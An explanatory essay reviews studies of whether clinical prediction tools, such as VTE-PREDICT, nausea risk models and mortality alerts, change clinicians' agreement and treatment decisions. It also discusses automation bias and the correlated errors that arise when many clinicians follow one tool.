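A patient who has had a clot in a vein takes anticoagulant drugs for at least three months. After that, stopping the drugs raises the risk of another clot, and continuing them indefinitely raises the risk of a bleed. The VTE-PREDICT calculator estimates both risks with and without treatment.

Duijzer, de Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians' decision making in fictional patients*, tested whether the calculator's estimates change what clinicians propose. They randomised 93 clinicians, mostly specialists at academic hospitals, into two groups and gave everyone the same six written cases. One group decided without predictions, while the other saw each patient's five-year risks of a new clot and of a bleed. Clinicians could stop anticoagulants (including after a fixed extension), continue them indefinitely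 or propose something else. After finishing, the first group saw the risks and decided again.

The researchers measured consensus as the share of clinicians who chose the most popular answer.

| Case | Consensus without the risks | Consensus with the risks | First group's answers that changed once they saw the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 5% |
| 2 | 66% | 62% | 67% |
| 3 | 77% | 76% | 24% |
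| 4 | 54% | 44% | 42% |
| 5 | 77% | 42% | 55% |
| 6 | 81% | 74% | 16% |
| All | 76% | 67% | 35% |

Individual clinicians changed about a third of their decisions after seeing the predictions, but consensus was lower with the predictions in all six cases. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the study does not show that the calculator reduces agreement. It does make a gain as large as the one in the oncology panels look unlikely.

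Consensus and kappa are different measures, but the published counts allow a rough estimate of kappa. Two clinicians picked at random would have given the same answer 64% of the time without seeing the predicted risks and 55% of the time with them, which gives a kappa of about 0.34 without the risks and 0.23 with them. Six cases are few for estimating kappa, and case 1, on which almost everybody agreed, raises both figures.

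In Case 5, clinicians agreed less when they saw the patient's predicted risks. The patient was a 72-year-old woman with a second clot, this one in the lung and with no obvious cause. Of the 43 clinicians who did not see her risks, 33 would have continued the drugs indefinitely, as one might expect after two clots. The other group saw that continuing meant a 15% risk of bleeding over five years. Of its 38 members, 16 would have continued, 10 would have stopped and 12 wanted something else. Two clinicians picked at random from the same group would have agreed 61% of the time without the risks and 33% with them, which is no better than if they had chosen among the three answers at random. The pattern of answers differed significantly between the groups.

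Uneven dropout weakens the comparison. By case 5, ten of the 48 clinicians in the group with predictions had dropped out, compared with two of the 45 in the other group. Some may have left because the researchers asked the group with predictions to use the online calculator themselves from case 4 onwards, and those who stayed may not have been typical. However, the team included people who had developed the calculator, who had no obvious reason to want this result.

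Case 2 is also relevant to the oncology studies. The patient was 85, with a 22% risk of bleeding if she continued treatment. When the first group saw her risks, 67% of its members changed their answer, mostly to a shorter course. But clinicians who had the risks from the beginning chose much the same treatments as clinicians who never saw them. The first group's final decisions therefore differed significantly from those of clinicians who had the same information from the start. Duijzer and colleagues suspect that clinicians who had already chosen a treatment were startled by the bleeding risk and overcorrected. All three oncology panels also answered before and after seeing the score, so the changes they recorded may be larger than those in a clinic where clinicians see the score with the rest of the file.

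### Whether an accepted cut-off explains the difference

The contrast may arise because oncologists had an agreed rule for acting on the number and the clot specialists, who used VTE-PREDICT, did not. A guideline that recommends chemotherapy for scores of 26 or more supplies the treatment threshold that clinicians would otherwise each set for themselves. Duijzer and colleagues wrote their cases around patients for whom guidelines give no consistent answer, and they point out that the calculator comes with no guidance on how to weigh a bleed against a clot. They suggest that some clinicians treat the two as equally bad, while others care more about one.

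The Hungarian panel provides the best support for this interpretation. Its specialists all had the same score for each patient, yet they agreed nearly completely where the guideline gave a firm instruction and poorly where it used the word "consider". If the score alone had produced the agreement, they should have agreed about the "consider" patients too. The smaller gain in the Middle East, under older cut-offs, also supports this interpretation.

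The evidence is still indirect. The guideline is worded differently for patients in the "consider" group, but the trials also left the benefit of chemotherapy in doubt for these patients, so oncologists had a real reason to disagree about them. And the 41-year-old with a score of 24 belongs in the "consider" group, yet 14 of the 16 oncologists in Licata's panel gave the same answer.

The clot study also differed from the oncology panels in ways unrelated to cut-offs. Its clinicians came from several specialties and continents, chose from three answers instead of two, and had to balance two opposing risks instead of reading one score.

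Some of them may also have trusted the calculator less than their colleagues did. In the group that saw the risks from the start, 10% doubted that they were credible and 24% found them hard to apply. Differences in trust alone can make decisions vary more, as the arithmetic of uneven weights showed. None of these studies tested the effect of a cut-off directly by showing two groups of clinicians the same risks and giving only one group a cut-off.

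### When the average moves

Some studies that seem relevant to consistency measured something else. Thurtle, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding of prognosis in non-metastatic prostate cancer*, tested PREDICT Prostate, which estimates a man's chance of surviving 15 years with and without radical treatment (surgery or radiotherapy intended to cure). They showed 12 written cases to 190 clinicians, most of them urologists. One group saw the tool's estimates for six of the cases, and a second group saw them for the other six.

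If the tool's estimates are right, clinicians without the tool overestimated deaths from prostate cancer by an average factor of 1.9, and the survival benefit of radical treatment by a factor of 5.4. When they saw the tool's estimates, they were less inclined to recommend radical treatment in 11 of the 12 cases, significantly so in seven. For a 75-year-old with a small, intermediate-grade cancer, the average likelihood of recommending it fell from 32.5% to 19.1%. Yet most participants said that the tool's estimates were similar to what they had expected.

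Thurtle and colleagues suggest that the tool may reduce variability in recommendations, but they report only how the averages changed. A lower average can accompany more agreement or less. Clinicians agree more if the share in favour of treatment falls from 30% to 10%, but less if it falls from 90% to 60%. Three of the four authors had helped to develop the tool, and its estimates were the standard for judging the clinicians' estimates.

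Other studies measure accuracy instead of agreement. In a 2026 trial by Chen, Tong and Deng, 12 cancer surgeons assessed 166 past patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver, with and without a machine-learning model, five weeks apart. The model improved their forecasts of death within three years by 0.091 on the AUC scale, though the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing (0.001) to 0.181. The surgeons also worked faster and felt more confident with the model. The trial measured forecasts, so it does not show whether the surgeons would have chosen the same treatment for the same patient.

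### Following advice without converging

Even when doctors follow a tool's advice more often, their prescribing may vary as much as before. *Do decision support systems influence variation in prescription?* (de Jong, Groenewegen and colleagues, 2009) studied a Dutch system that suggests drugs once a GP has entered a diagnosis. The system gives guideline advice rather than a prognosis, so the study is only indirect evidence about prognostic tools, but it uses real prescriptions. It compared 2001 records from 44 GPs who consulted the system daily with those from 43 who never did, across 82 diagnoses.

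Daily users prescribed in line with the advice 89% of the time, compared with 75% for non-users. De Jong and colleagues measured how much each GP's prescriptions for a diagnosis varied by squaring each drug's share of those prescriptions and adding the squares. On a scale where 100 means that the GP always prescribes the same drug, a GP who gives one drug to 80% of patients and another to 20% scores 64 + 4 = 68. Daily users averaged 40.3 and non-users 41.4, which is no real difference.

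The index describes how one GP spreads prescriptions over different drugs, so it can't show whether the system changed how much doctors differed from one another. Two GPs who each always prescribe a single drug would both score 100, even if their drugs were different. Daily users were no more likely to settle on a single drug, perhaps because the system suggested four drugs per diagnosis on average and sometimes advised trying them in sequence. GPs also chose whether to use the system, and those who did may already have been keener on guidelines.

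Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, tested a radiotherapy program they had built. Halfway through a course of treatment, it predicts the chance of controlling the tumour and the chance of harming healthy tissue for a range of doses, then recommends a specific dose for the remaining sessions. Nine doctors chose doses for eight past patients with lung cancer, and eight doctors chose doses for nine with liver cancer, first without the program and then with it. After seeing its output, they changed 57% of the lung doses and 47% of the liver doses.

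Kappa suits choices between categories. For doses, the researchers used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in doses that comes from differences between patients. It would be 1 if every doctor gave a particular patient the same dose, and 0 if the doses had nothing to do with who the patient was. Niraula and colleagues reported in an earlier preprint of the study that the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer when doctors used the program. Even with the program, about four-fifths of the variation came from something other than differences between patients. The gain is uncertain because the margins of error are wide (0.04 to 0.58 for lung cancer with the program) and overlap heavily with those for the unaided decisions.

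A dose recommended by new software apparently influences doctors less than an established cut-off does. Two of the nine lung evaluators made no changes, and one of them explained that several major trials had found no benefit from higher doses in lung cancer. The same doctor did cut a liver patient's dose per session from 7 to 4 units when the program recommended 4.2.

### High and low users of CT scans

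If a tool makes care more consistent, doctors who use a test or treatment often should use it less, and those who rarely use it should use it more. An average can hide both changes. EmbED, a study of a decision aid built into the electronic records of five centres, reportedly found this pattern for CT scans, though ordering a scan is a diagnostic decision, not a prognostic one. According to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), CT use fell by 6–10% among physicians who had ordered many scans and rose slightly among those who had ordered few. The same paper also cites a randomised trial in Calgary in which decision support had no significant effect on CT use.

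Convergence would produce the EmbED pattern, but the same pattern can arise without any tool. A doctor who ordered unusually many scans one year, partly because of the patients who happened to come in, will tend to order fewer the next, and one who ordered unusually few will tend to order more. Only a comparison with similar doctors who did not have the tool can separate this drift towards the average from a real effect.

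### Agreement and the right answer

The agreement figures above do not measure whether the decisions were good for patients, and clinicians can agree on a mistake. For the 21-gene assay, TAILORx and RxPONDER provide separate evidence that the shared rule is sound, because they followed patients to see who benefited from chemotherapy. The radiotherapy study had no comparable evidence, because each past patient had received only one course of treatment and nobody knows how a different dose would have turned out.

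Judged by the assay, the Hungarian panel's five specialists were nearly always right when they agreed in the first round that a patient could do without chemotherapy, but often wrong when they agreed that she needed it. Before seeing the scores, all five advised against chemotherapy for 51 patients, and 50 of those patients turned out to have scores of 25 or less. When the specialists had agreed in favour of chemotherapy, the scores often changed their minds, and fewer than half of those patients went on to start it.

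Disagreement is not a reliable sign of error either. In case 5 of the clot study, the clinicians who saw no predictions may have agreed because few of them had thought hard about bleeding. Duijzer and colleagues note that clinicians tend to concentrate on preventing another clot, and that many count only major bleeds, whereas the calculator also includes less serious ones that still need attention. The clinicians who saw predictions of both risks may have split between continuing and stopping treatment because the decision was close. The researchers had told them to ignore the patient's preferences, which might have settled the decision in a real consultation.

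The panel may not have chosen the best treatment even in the case where its members converged most strikingly. Chemotherapy can shut down the ovaries, which slows hormone-sensitive tumours, and this may explain some or all of chemotherapy's benefit in younger women with scores like the 41-year-old's. Drugs can suppress the ovaries without chemotherapy. The OFSET trial gives all its patients ovarian suppression and hormone-blocking drugs, but only some of them chemotherapy. If chemotherapy turns out to add nothing, the 14 oncologists who came to agree on it will have favoured a harsher treatment than the woman needed.

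## Why some predictions change treatment and others do not

A prediction can change what a doctor believes without changing the patient's treatment. In one case, GPs revised their estimates of cancer risk but rarely changed their referrals. Even an accurate prediction may not help a patient unless the doctor sees it in time, cares about the outcome, knows how to respond and has a treatment that works.

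Designers have the most control over whether the doctor knows what to do. An assistive tool, such as VTE-PREDICT, shows only the predicted risk, whereas a directive tool also recommends an action. In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) point out that there was hardly any evidence for researchers' long-held assumption that directive tools change practice more. Nobody had tested both formats of one tool on the same doctors in the same hospital, although their own team came close in two studies of nausea after surgery.

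### A predicted risk on the anaesthetist's screen

Nausea and vomiting are common in the first 24 hours after a general anaesthetic. Anaesthetists can reduce the risk with any of three drugs, or by giving the anaesthetic into a vein instead of as a gas. Guidelines advise using more of these measures for patients at higher risk.

The University Medical Center Utrecht had a model that predicts the risk from seven facts about the patient, including age, sex, smoking status, and history of motion sickness. Researchers had developed it at another Dutch hospital, and it ranked Utrecht's patients poorly at first, with a C statistic of 0.62. After the team adjusted the model to local records, the C statistic rose to 0.68, which is still moderate.

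Between March 2006 and December 2007, the team ran a trial with 79 anaesthetists and more than 12,000 patients. They randomised anaesthetists rather than patients because a doctor who saw predictions for some patients might apply what she learned to the rest. In one group, the anaesthetist's screen showed the patient's predicted risk throughout the operation. These anaesthetists also attended teaching sessions about the model and the drugs, and after a year each received an email with the number of their own patients who had felt sick. But nobody told them how many measures to use at a given risk. The other group worked as usual.

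The analysis covered 11,613 patients and the 57 anaesthetists who had each treated at least 50 of them. The researchers divided patients into ten bands by predicted risk, and the table shows four of these bands. The averages are calculated from the published percentages.

| Predicted risk | Preventive measures per patient, usual care | Preventive measures per patient, risk shown | Nausea or vomiting, usual care | Nausea or vomiting, risk shown |
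|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
| 37–42% | 0.64 | 0.74 | 45% | 43% |
| 52–59% | 0.91 | 1.21 | 64% | 58% |
| 59–81% | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |
| All patients | 0.66 | 0.75 | 43% | 41% |

Anaesthetists who saw the risks did more for high-risk patients and slightly less for low-risk ones, as the guidelines intend. Yet their patients felt sick about as often as everyone else's. The odds ratio for nausea or vomiting was 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.10. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.)

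The published effect on prescribing seems much larger than the one in the table. After adjusting for the patient's risk, the passage of time and differences between anaesthetists, the researchers reported that anaesthetists who saw the risks used preventive measures at 2.0 times the rate of their colleagues (1.6 to 2.4). In the raw counts, the average rose by only 0.09 measures per patient, or about one extra measure for every 11 patients.

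### Why the extra drugs made so little difference

When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that each preventive drug would cut the risk of nausea by about a quarter. On that assumption, a rough calculation gives the fall to expect from the change in prescribing:

expected fall = extra measures per patient × 0.25 × usual risk

For all patients, this is 0.09 × 0.25 × 43%, or about one percentage point, while the researchers had hoped for ten. Even if the predictions were accurate and the drugs worked as expected, the anaesthetists had changed their behaviour too little to make a visible difference across the hospital.

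This explanation works less well for the patients at highest risk. They each received about half a measure more, which should have lowered their rate of nausea by eight or nine points, but the rate fell by only one. In the band just below, it fell by six points, close to the predicted five or so. Chance could explain some of this unevenness, since each band held only a tenth of the patients.

The researchers considered two other explanations. The model may have been too weak to improve on the anaesthetists' own judgement, because those who saw no predictions already did about four times as much for patients in the highest band as for those in the lowest. Or the drugs may work less well in ordinary practice than in the trials that showed they worked, many of which enrolled only high-risk groups such as women having keyhole surgery. The trial tested the prediction, the doctor's response and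 the drugs together, so it could not show which had failed.

### Adding a recommendation

*Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) then tested a directive version in the same hospital. This version showed the predicted risk with a recommendation for preventive treatment, based largely on international guidelines. The study included 1,483 patients who stayed in hospital after planned surgery, and compared those treated before the new version came into use with those treated after.

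With the recommendations, anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients an average of 0.5 more drugs (0.4 to 0.6). This time nausea also fell, with an odds ratio of 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) for high-risk patients. An odds ratio of 0.60 would lower the 43% nausea rate in the earlier trial's usual-care group to about 31%.

| | Risk alone | Risk with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
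| Design | Randomised by anaesthetist | Before and after |
| Patients | 11,613, including day cases | 1,483, all staying in hospital |
| Extra preventive measures | 0.09 per patient overall | 0.5 per higher-risk patient |
| Odds ratio for nausea or vomiting | 0.97 (0.87–1.10) | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) |

The before-after study is weaker evidence than the randomised trial because its results mix the tool's effect with the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods. In a randomised trial, both groups of doctors work in the same months, so a new surgical technique or a general change in habits affects them equally. Kappen and colleagues point out that 34 of the 42 senior anaesthetists in the before-after study had been in the earlier trial and had received its results. Knowing that their patients still felt sick despite the predictions may have led them to prescribe more, with or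 without a recommendation.

The size of the improvement is also a little surprising. If 69% of high-risk patients would normally feel sick, as in the trial's highest band, an average of half an extra drug per patient should reduce that to about 60%. An odds ratio of 0.45 corresponds to a fall to 50%. The confidence interval is wide enough to include the smaller fall, so the recommendation's true effect may have been more modest than the estimate. Better choices of drug, or some unrelated change in care, could also have contributed.

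Nausea fell most among the patients at highest risk, for whom the tool recommended more treatment. A general change in the hospital would not necessarily produce that pattern, so Kappen and colleagues think it plausible that the tool caused the improvement. But the claim that a directive format works better than an assistive one is based on comparing two studies from different years with different patients. Day cases made up about a third of the patients in the trial and none in the later study, and they have less to gain from prevention because their risk of nausea is much lower. A fair test would randomly assign anaesthetists to see the predicted risk with or without the recommendation.

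### What the anaesthetists said

The team also asked the anaesthetists why a bare number had been hard to use. In *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*, Kappen, van Loon and colleagues (2016) interviewed eight doctors at the end of the randomised trial and then surveyed all 57. The doctors they interviewed described three obstacles.

Nausea was not a major concern for the doctors. One senior anaesthetist compared it to feeling ill on a bumpy bus ride, an unpleasant part of the trip rather than a complication. Anaesthetists also see little of it, because most patients who get sick do so on the ward, after leaving the recovery room. A doctor who had received no predictions or feedback guessed that perhaps one patient in ten was affected. Another, who had received the feedback email, said the real figures were "shockingly higher" than expected.

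Most of the doctors also decided by intuition. They knew roughly which patients were at risk, but they did not estimate a percentage and compare it with a treatment threshold. Those who saw the predictions believed they had used them but couldn't explain how. A predicted risk of 55% is not much help to a doctor who has never considered whether to add a second drug at 40% or at 60%.

The third obstacle was that the model predicted nausea but not the side effects of the drugs used to prevent it. These drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm or raise blood sugar in some patients. Several doctors were reluctant to use one or two of them, though they couldn't say why. The anaesthetist still had to weigh the drugs' benefit against their side effects while looking after an unconscious patient.

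Doctors who had worked with the predictions expected to follow a recommendation most of the time if the tool gave one. Those who had not seen the predictions thought a recommendation would add little. With only eight interviews, this difference could be due to chance, but the first group may have learned from experience how much doctors still have to work out when they are given only a percentage.

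The Utrecht software was convenient to use. It calculated the risk automatically, filled in missing facts from other information in the record, and displayed the result where the anaesthetist was already looking. This convenience probably matters, given how many clinicians dropped out of the VTE-PREDICT study around the time they had to operate the calculator themselves. But the randomised trial shows that even a conveniently displayed prediction can have little effect. Kappen and colleagues suggest that a probability without a recommendation may be enough for doctors who already reason in probabilities, and that designers should find out how the intended users make decisions before choosing a format.

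### Accurate forecasts that left care unchanged

SUPPORT, an American trial published in 1995, was the largest early test of prognostic information in hospital care. It enrolled 4,804 seriously ill patients in five teaching hospitals. Doctors in the intervention group received printed estimates of each patient's chance of surviving for up to six months. A specially trained nurse also talked with patients and families about the prognosis and their wishes, and passed this information to the doctors.

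An earlier phase of the project had found that fewer than half of the doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation. The intervention did not improve doctors' knowledge of these wishes. It also did not lead them to write do-not-resuscitate orders sooner, reduce patients' time in intensive care before death, relieve patients' pain or lower the use of hospital resources.

SUPPORT suggests that presenting predictions better is not enough to change treatment. The doctors had a nurse to help them use the forecasts, but they had no specific action to take at a specific moment. A patient with a 30% chance of living six months might want everything tried or might want to go home, so the estimate alone does not determine the treatment. Doctors could accept the forecast and still carry on with their existing plan.

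Ahmad, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure*, tested a simpler intervention in a randomised trial called REVEAL-HF. When a clinician was treating a patient in the intervention group, the electronic record displayed the patient's predicted risk of dying within a year. It did not suggest what to do. The trial included 3,124 patients, and its main outcome combined readmission within 30 days with death within a year. This happened to 38.9% of the patients whose clinicians received the alert and to 39.3% of the others. (2 Minute Medicine, a news service for doctors, describes these as rates of readmission alone.)

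Treatment did not change either. Clinicians in the two groups prescribed similar drugs and referred similar numbers of patients to palliative care. They also had little opportunity to become familiar with the alert's predictions, since the typical clinician saw only five in a year. When asked in the record whether they agreed with the predicted risk, clinicians answered "not sure" in 64% of responses and said it seemed appropriate in 29%. Many clinicians apparently had no firm view of the patient's risk to compare with the prediction.

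Ahmad told a conference that the results cast doubt on whether accurate prognostic information is enough to improve decisions, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. His team wrote in the published paper, quoted by the medical news site AJMC, of the "limited utility of an information-alone approach". They also acknowledged that the information might have helped some types of patient whom the trial was too small to examine separately.

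One possible reason for the null result is that doctors did not need to know the patient's risk of death to choose treatment. Guidelines recommend the main heart failure drugs for eligible patients whether their risk is 10% or 30%. A doctor who has not prescribed one may have overlooked it or may be worried about the patient's blood pressure or kidneys, and a mortality forecast helps with neither problem.

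In the more recent MARS-ED trial, researchers in Maastricht randomised emergency patients under internal medicine specialists to treatment with or without a machine-learning risk score (ReachMD, *MARS-ED Trial*, 2026). The score discriminated well, with an AUC of 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90), at least as good as the clinicians' intuition. But it changed the treatment plan of only one of the 644 patients whose doctors could see it. Hospital admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups, and clinicians who rated the score thought it added little.

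An emergency doctor has to find out what is wrong with a patient and treat it. Knowing that the patient is at high risk of death might make the doctor more careful, but she still has to work out whether the cause is an infection or a bleed. If she already thinks the patient is very ill, an accurate score mostly confirms it.

### When a better estimate crosses no threshold

These trials do not show whether clinicians ignored the predictions or believed them and saw no reason to act. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) separated the two possibilities in a vignette study of 51 oncologists, who read three cases of lung cancer that had spread. The oncologists estimated each patient's survival in months and decided whether to recommend palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and can accompany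 cancer treatment, or advance care planning, in which patients set out their wishes for future care. They then saw a survival estimate that supposedly came from a machine-learning algorithm, and answered again.

The oncologists' initial estimates were accurate 54.9% of the time. They revised these estimates after seeing the algorithm's prediction, and their accuracy improved by 20.9% on average (13.9 to 27.9). Their recommendations about palliative care barely changed.

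The gain in accuracy calls for some caution because the algorithm was hypothetical and the researchers judged the answers against an established prognostic index for lung cancer, not against how long real patients lived. The result is good evidence that the oncologists accepted the advice, but weaker evidence that their own forecasts became more accurate.

Their unchanged recommendations may also have been reasonable. Guidelines advise early palliative care for people with advanced cancer, so an oncologist who would recommend it to a patient with 18 months to live would also recommend it to one with eight. Both estimates fall on the same side of the treatment threshold. If researchers study a decision with a very low threshold, they will find little effect however much the doctors trust the tool.

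### Forecasts joined to a prompt

Parikh had also worked on a trial that used mortality predictions differently. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and Small, 2020) describes the trial, which aimed to get oncologists at the University of Pennsylvania to hold more "serious illness conversations". In these conversations, a clinician asks patients with cancer about their goals and what they would want if they became sicker. Most oncologists accept that the conversations are worthwhile but put them off.

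The researchers combined risk predictions with peer comparisons and reminders. A weekly email showed clinicians how many conversations they and their colleagues had held, and listed upcoming patients whom an algorithm had identified as being at high risk of death within six months. On the morning of the appointment, clinicians got a text reminding them to consider a conversation, unless they had opted out.

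The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of clinicians start the intervention at different, randomly chosen times. Because some groups have started while others have not, researchers can separate the effect of the intervention from a general change over time. The Utrecht before-after study could not separate the two in this way.

Among 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients, the share of patient encounters with a documented conversation rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. For patients the algorithm identified as high-risk, it rose about fourfold, from 3.6% to 15.2%, but clinicians still recorded no conversation in about 85% of these encounters.

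In a longer follow-up in 2023, among patients who died, the proportion who received chemotherapy or other systemic cancer treatment in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The conversations may therefore have spared some people a last course of treatment. However, the team found no change in hospice enrolment, deaths in hospital or use of intensive care near the end of life.

The Pennsylvania trial compared all the parts of its intervention together with none, so the contrast with REVEAL-HF does not establish that the same kind of prediction works once someone attaches an action to it. Text messages and comparisons with colleagues might have increased the number of conversations even if someone had drawn up the lists by hand. The trials also measured different outcomes, and persuading an oncologist to start a conversation is easier than preventing a death from heart failure.

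A second trial by the Yale researchers behind REVEAL-HF suggests that recommendations can change treatment without a forecast. In PROMPT-HF, Wilson, Desai, Ahmad and colleagues randomised 100 clinicians who treated people with a weakened heart. One group received alerts naming the guideline-recommended drugs that each patient was eligible for but not taking. Within 30 days, clinicians added at least one recommended type of drug for 26% of patients in the alert group, compared with 19% under usual care.

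The seven-point difference in PROMPT-HF is modest, but REVEAL-HF found no effect on prescribing. The trials enrolled different patients, as PROMPT-HF took place in outpatient clinics and included only people for whom the drugs were clearly indicated. Still, the PROMPT-HF alerts showed clinicians which indicated drugs a patient was not taking, while clinicians given a one-year risk of death in REVEAL-HF had to work out for themselves whether any treatment was missing.

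A prediction is most useful when it helps clinicians decide which patients should receive an intervention. The Pennsylvania team needed one because clinicians could not hold a long conversation at every appointment. The Utrecht team needed one because giving every drug to every patient would expose many people to side effects for little benefit. When every eligible patient should receive the treatment, as in PROMPT-HF, a reminder may be enough without a prediction.

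### What a recommendation leaves to judgement

A recommendation makes a decision easier because somebody else has already made part of it. In Utrecht, the people who wrote the recommendations chose how high a patient's risk must be to justify another drug. With the assistive version, each anaesthetist made that choice, usually without noticing. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that an assistive format leaves more room to combine the prediction with clinical judgement, but in their hospital it was the format that did not reduce nausea.

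That room for judgement is useful because the anaesthetist can consider facts that the model leaves out. The Utrecht model did not include how much opioid painkiller a patient was likely to need, though opioids cause nausea. It also left out illnesses that make particular drugs riskier. Dexamethasone can raise blood sugar, so an anaesthetist might sensibly withhold it from a patient with poorly controlled diabetes whose predicted risk calls for another drug. If she follows the recommendation to save effort, she may not consider the diabetes.

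Choosing a threshold also involves values that a hospital may not share with its patients. Kappen and colleagues write that a hospital aiming to eliminate nausea would have to use preventive drugs more liberally and set lower thresholds for recommending them. A single threshold applies that trade-off to every patient, although those who dread vomiting may welcome it and those who would rather take few drugs may not.

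Designers can choose from a range of formats between a number alone and an order. A tool can recommend an action and leave the doctor free to ignore it. It can also prompt the doctor to respond. Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues describe alerts of this kind in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* The alerts prompt hospital doctors to discuss a patient's goals of care but let them record that they disagree with the predicted risk of death. A tool can also make the action automatic unless someone objects. In one pilot programme, a high predicted risk led to a palliative care consultation unless the doctor opted out. The doctor keeps the final say in all three formats, but disagreeing takes more effort as the format becomes more directive.

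What a tool recommends matters as much as how forcefully it recommends it. A tool that recommends a third drug settles part of the treatment. The Pennsylvania system was insistent, with weekly comparisons and same-day reminders, but it prompted oncologists only to find out what the patient wanted. Oncologists who complied had less freedom over how to spend the appointment, and their patients had more chance to influence the treatment.

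## Following a prediction that is wrong

Anaesthetists in Utrecht prescribed more preventive drugs once a tool recommended them, and their patients seem to have been better off. The same readiness to follow a tool harms patients when its output is wrong. In some experiments with deliberately false advice, clinicians mostly kept to their own correct answers, but in others most of them followed the tool to a wrong answer.

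A predicted risk is wrong if it is much higher or lower than the rate at which the outcome occurs in similar patients. A doctor may suspect an error because the tool leaves something out, such as how fast the patient is declining, but a single patient's outcome cannot prove the prediction wrong. Most experiments on over-reliance use diagnosis or image reading, where a biopsy or an expert panel can establish the correct answer, so they are only indirect evidence about prognosis.

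### How automation bias works

Automation bias, first described by aviation researchers, is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the automation did not flag. It often arises because checking takes effort. A clinician can read a tool's output in a second, but verifying it might take a phone call or a search through old notes. She therefore looks for less information than she would without the tool, and gives less weight to whatever conflicts with the output. This saves time when the output is right, but it also takes away her best chance of discovering an error.

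Acting on a wrong output is an error of commission. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. The equivalent with a prognostic tool would be giving chemotherapy because the tool overestimated the risk of recurrence.

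Failing to act because the tool raised no alarm is an error of omission. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, but it suggests that a missing alert can be as harmful as a false one.

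### When following the tool is reasonable

A clinician can reason well and still follow a wrong prediction. Suppose she is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions, the tool is right in 90%, and she cannot tell from a case which of them to believe. She will make the fewest errors by following the tool every time. She will then be wrong in 10% of cases, but none of those errors comes from bias. Automation bias begins when she gives too little weight to evidence against the tool, or fails to look for evidence she could easily get.

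Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can outperform physicians only by sometimes contradicting them, yet physicians do not know what to do with information that conflicts with their own view. In the example above, if the clinician's errors and the tool's are independent, the two disagree in 26% of cases. The tool is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements and the clinician in the other eight. A clinician who always defers to the tool gives up a correct judgment in those eight cases, while one who never defers gets no benefit from it.

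Some people conclude that doctors should leave the decision to AI. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that a 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, co-written by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, argued that AI alone could outperform both physicians and physicians using AI. The argument is strongest where doctors cannot tell good advice from bad, because their corrections would do more harm than good. But average accuracy does not measure the effects of many doctors depending on one source.

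### When everyone makes the tool's mistakes

If three clinicians each err independently in 20% of cases, all three are wrong in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all follow a tool that errs in 10% of cases, each clinician is wrong half as often, but all three are wrong in 10% of cases, more than 12 times as often.

A second opinion catches 80% of the first clinician's errors when the two clinicians decide independently, but none when both follow the same tool. The middle row of the table assumes that each clinician follows the tool in a random half of cases and decides alone in the rest.

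| How the clinicians decide | Each one is wrong | All three are wrong | Errors a second opinion catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 0.8% | 80% |
| Following the tool half the time | 15% | 2.3% | 70% |
| Always following the tool | 10% | 10% | None |

Following the tool also removes disagreement among clinicians, which can warn that a decision is wrong. On yes-or-no decisions, the three independent clinicians would disagree in 48% of cases. Their majority vote would be wrong in 10.4% of cases, about as often as the tool, but in nearly all of those cases one clinician would have dissented. If everyone follows the tool, nobody dissents and kappa reaches 1, although one decision in ten is wrong.

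Real clinicians do not err independently, because they learn from similar textbooks and find the same cases hard. Even without a tool, they would be wrong together more than 0.8% of the time, so the example exaggerates the contrast.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this pattern. Eight French pathologists diagnosed 115 slides of larynx tissue with and without an AI model, at least two weeks apart. The average weighted kappa between pairs of pathologists, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, rose from 0.616 without the model to 0.736 with it.

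The slides included 39 invasive cancers, which gives 312 readings across the eight pathologists. Based on the published detection rates, the pathologists missed the cancer in about 54 readings without the model and 35 with it. The model missed six of the cancers, and 19 of the 35 misses were on those six slides. In five of the 19, the pathologist had apparently recognised the cancer when working alone. In the other 14, the pathologist had missed it both times, so most of the clustering probably reflects difficult slides rather than the model's influence. The model prevented more missed cancers than it caused, but the remaining misses were concentrated among patients whom another pathologist using the same model would help least.

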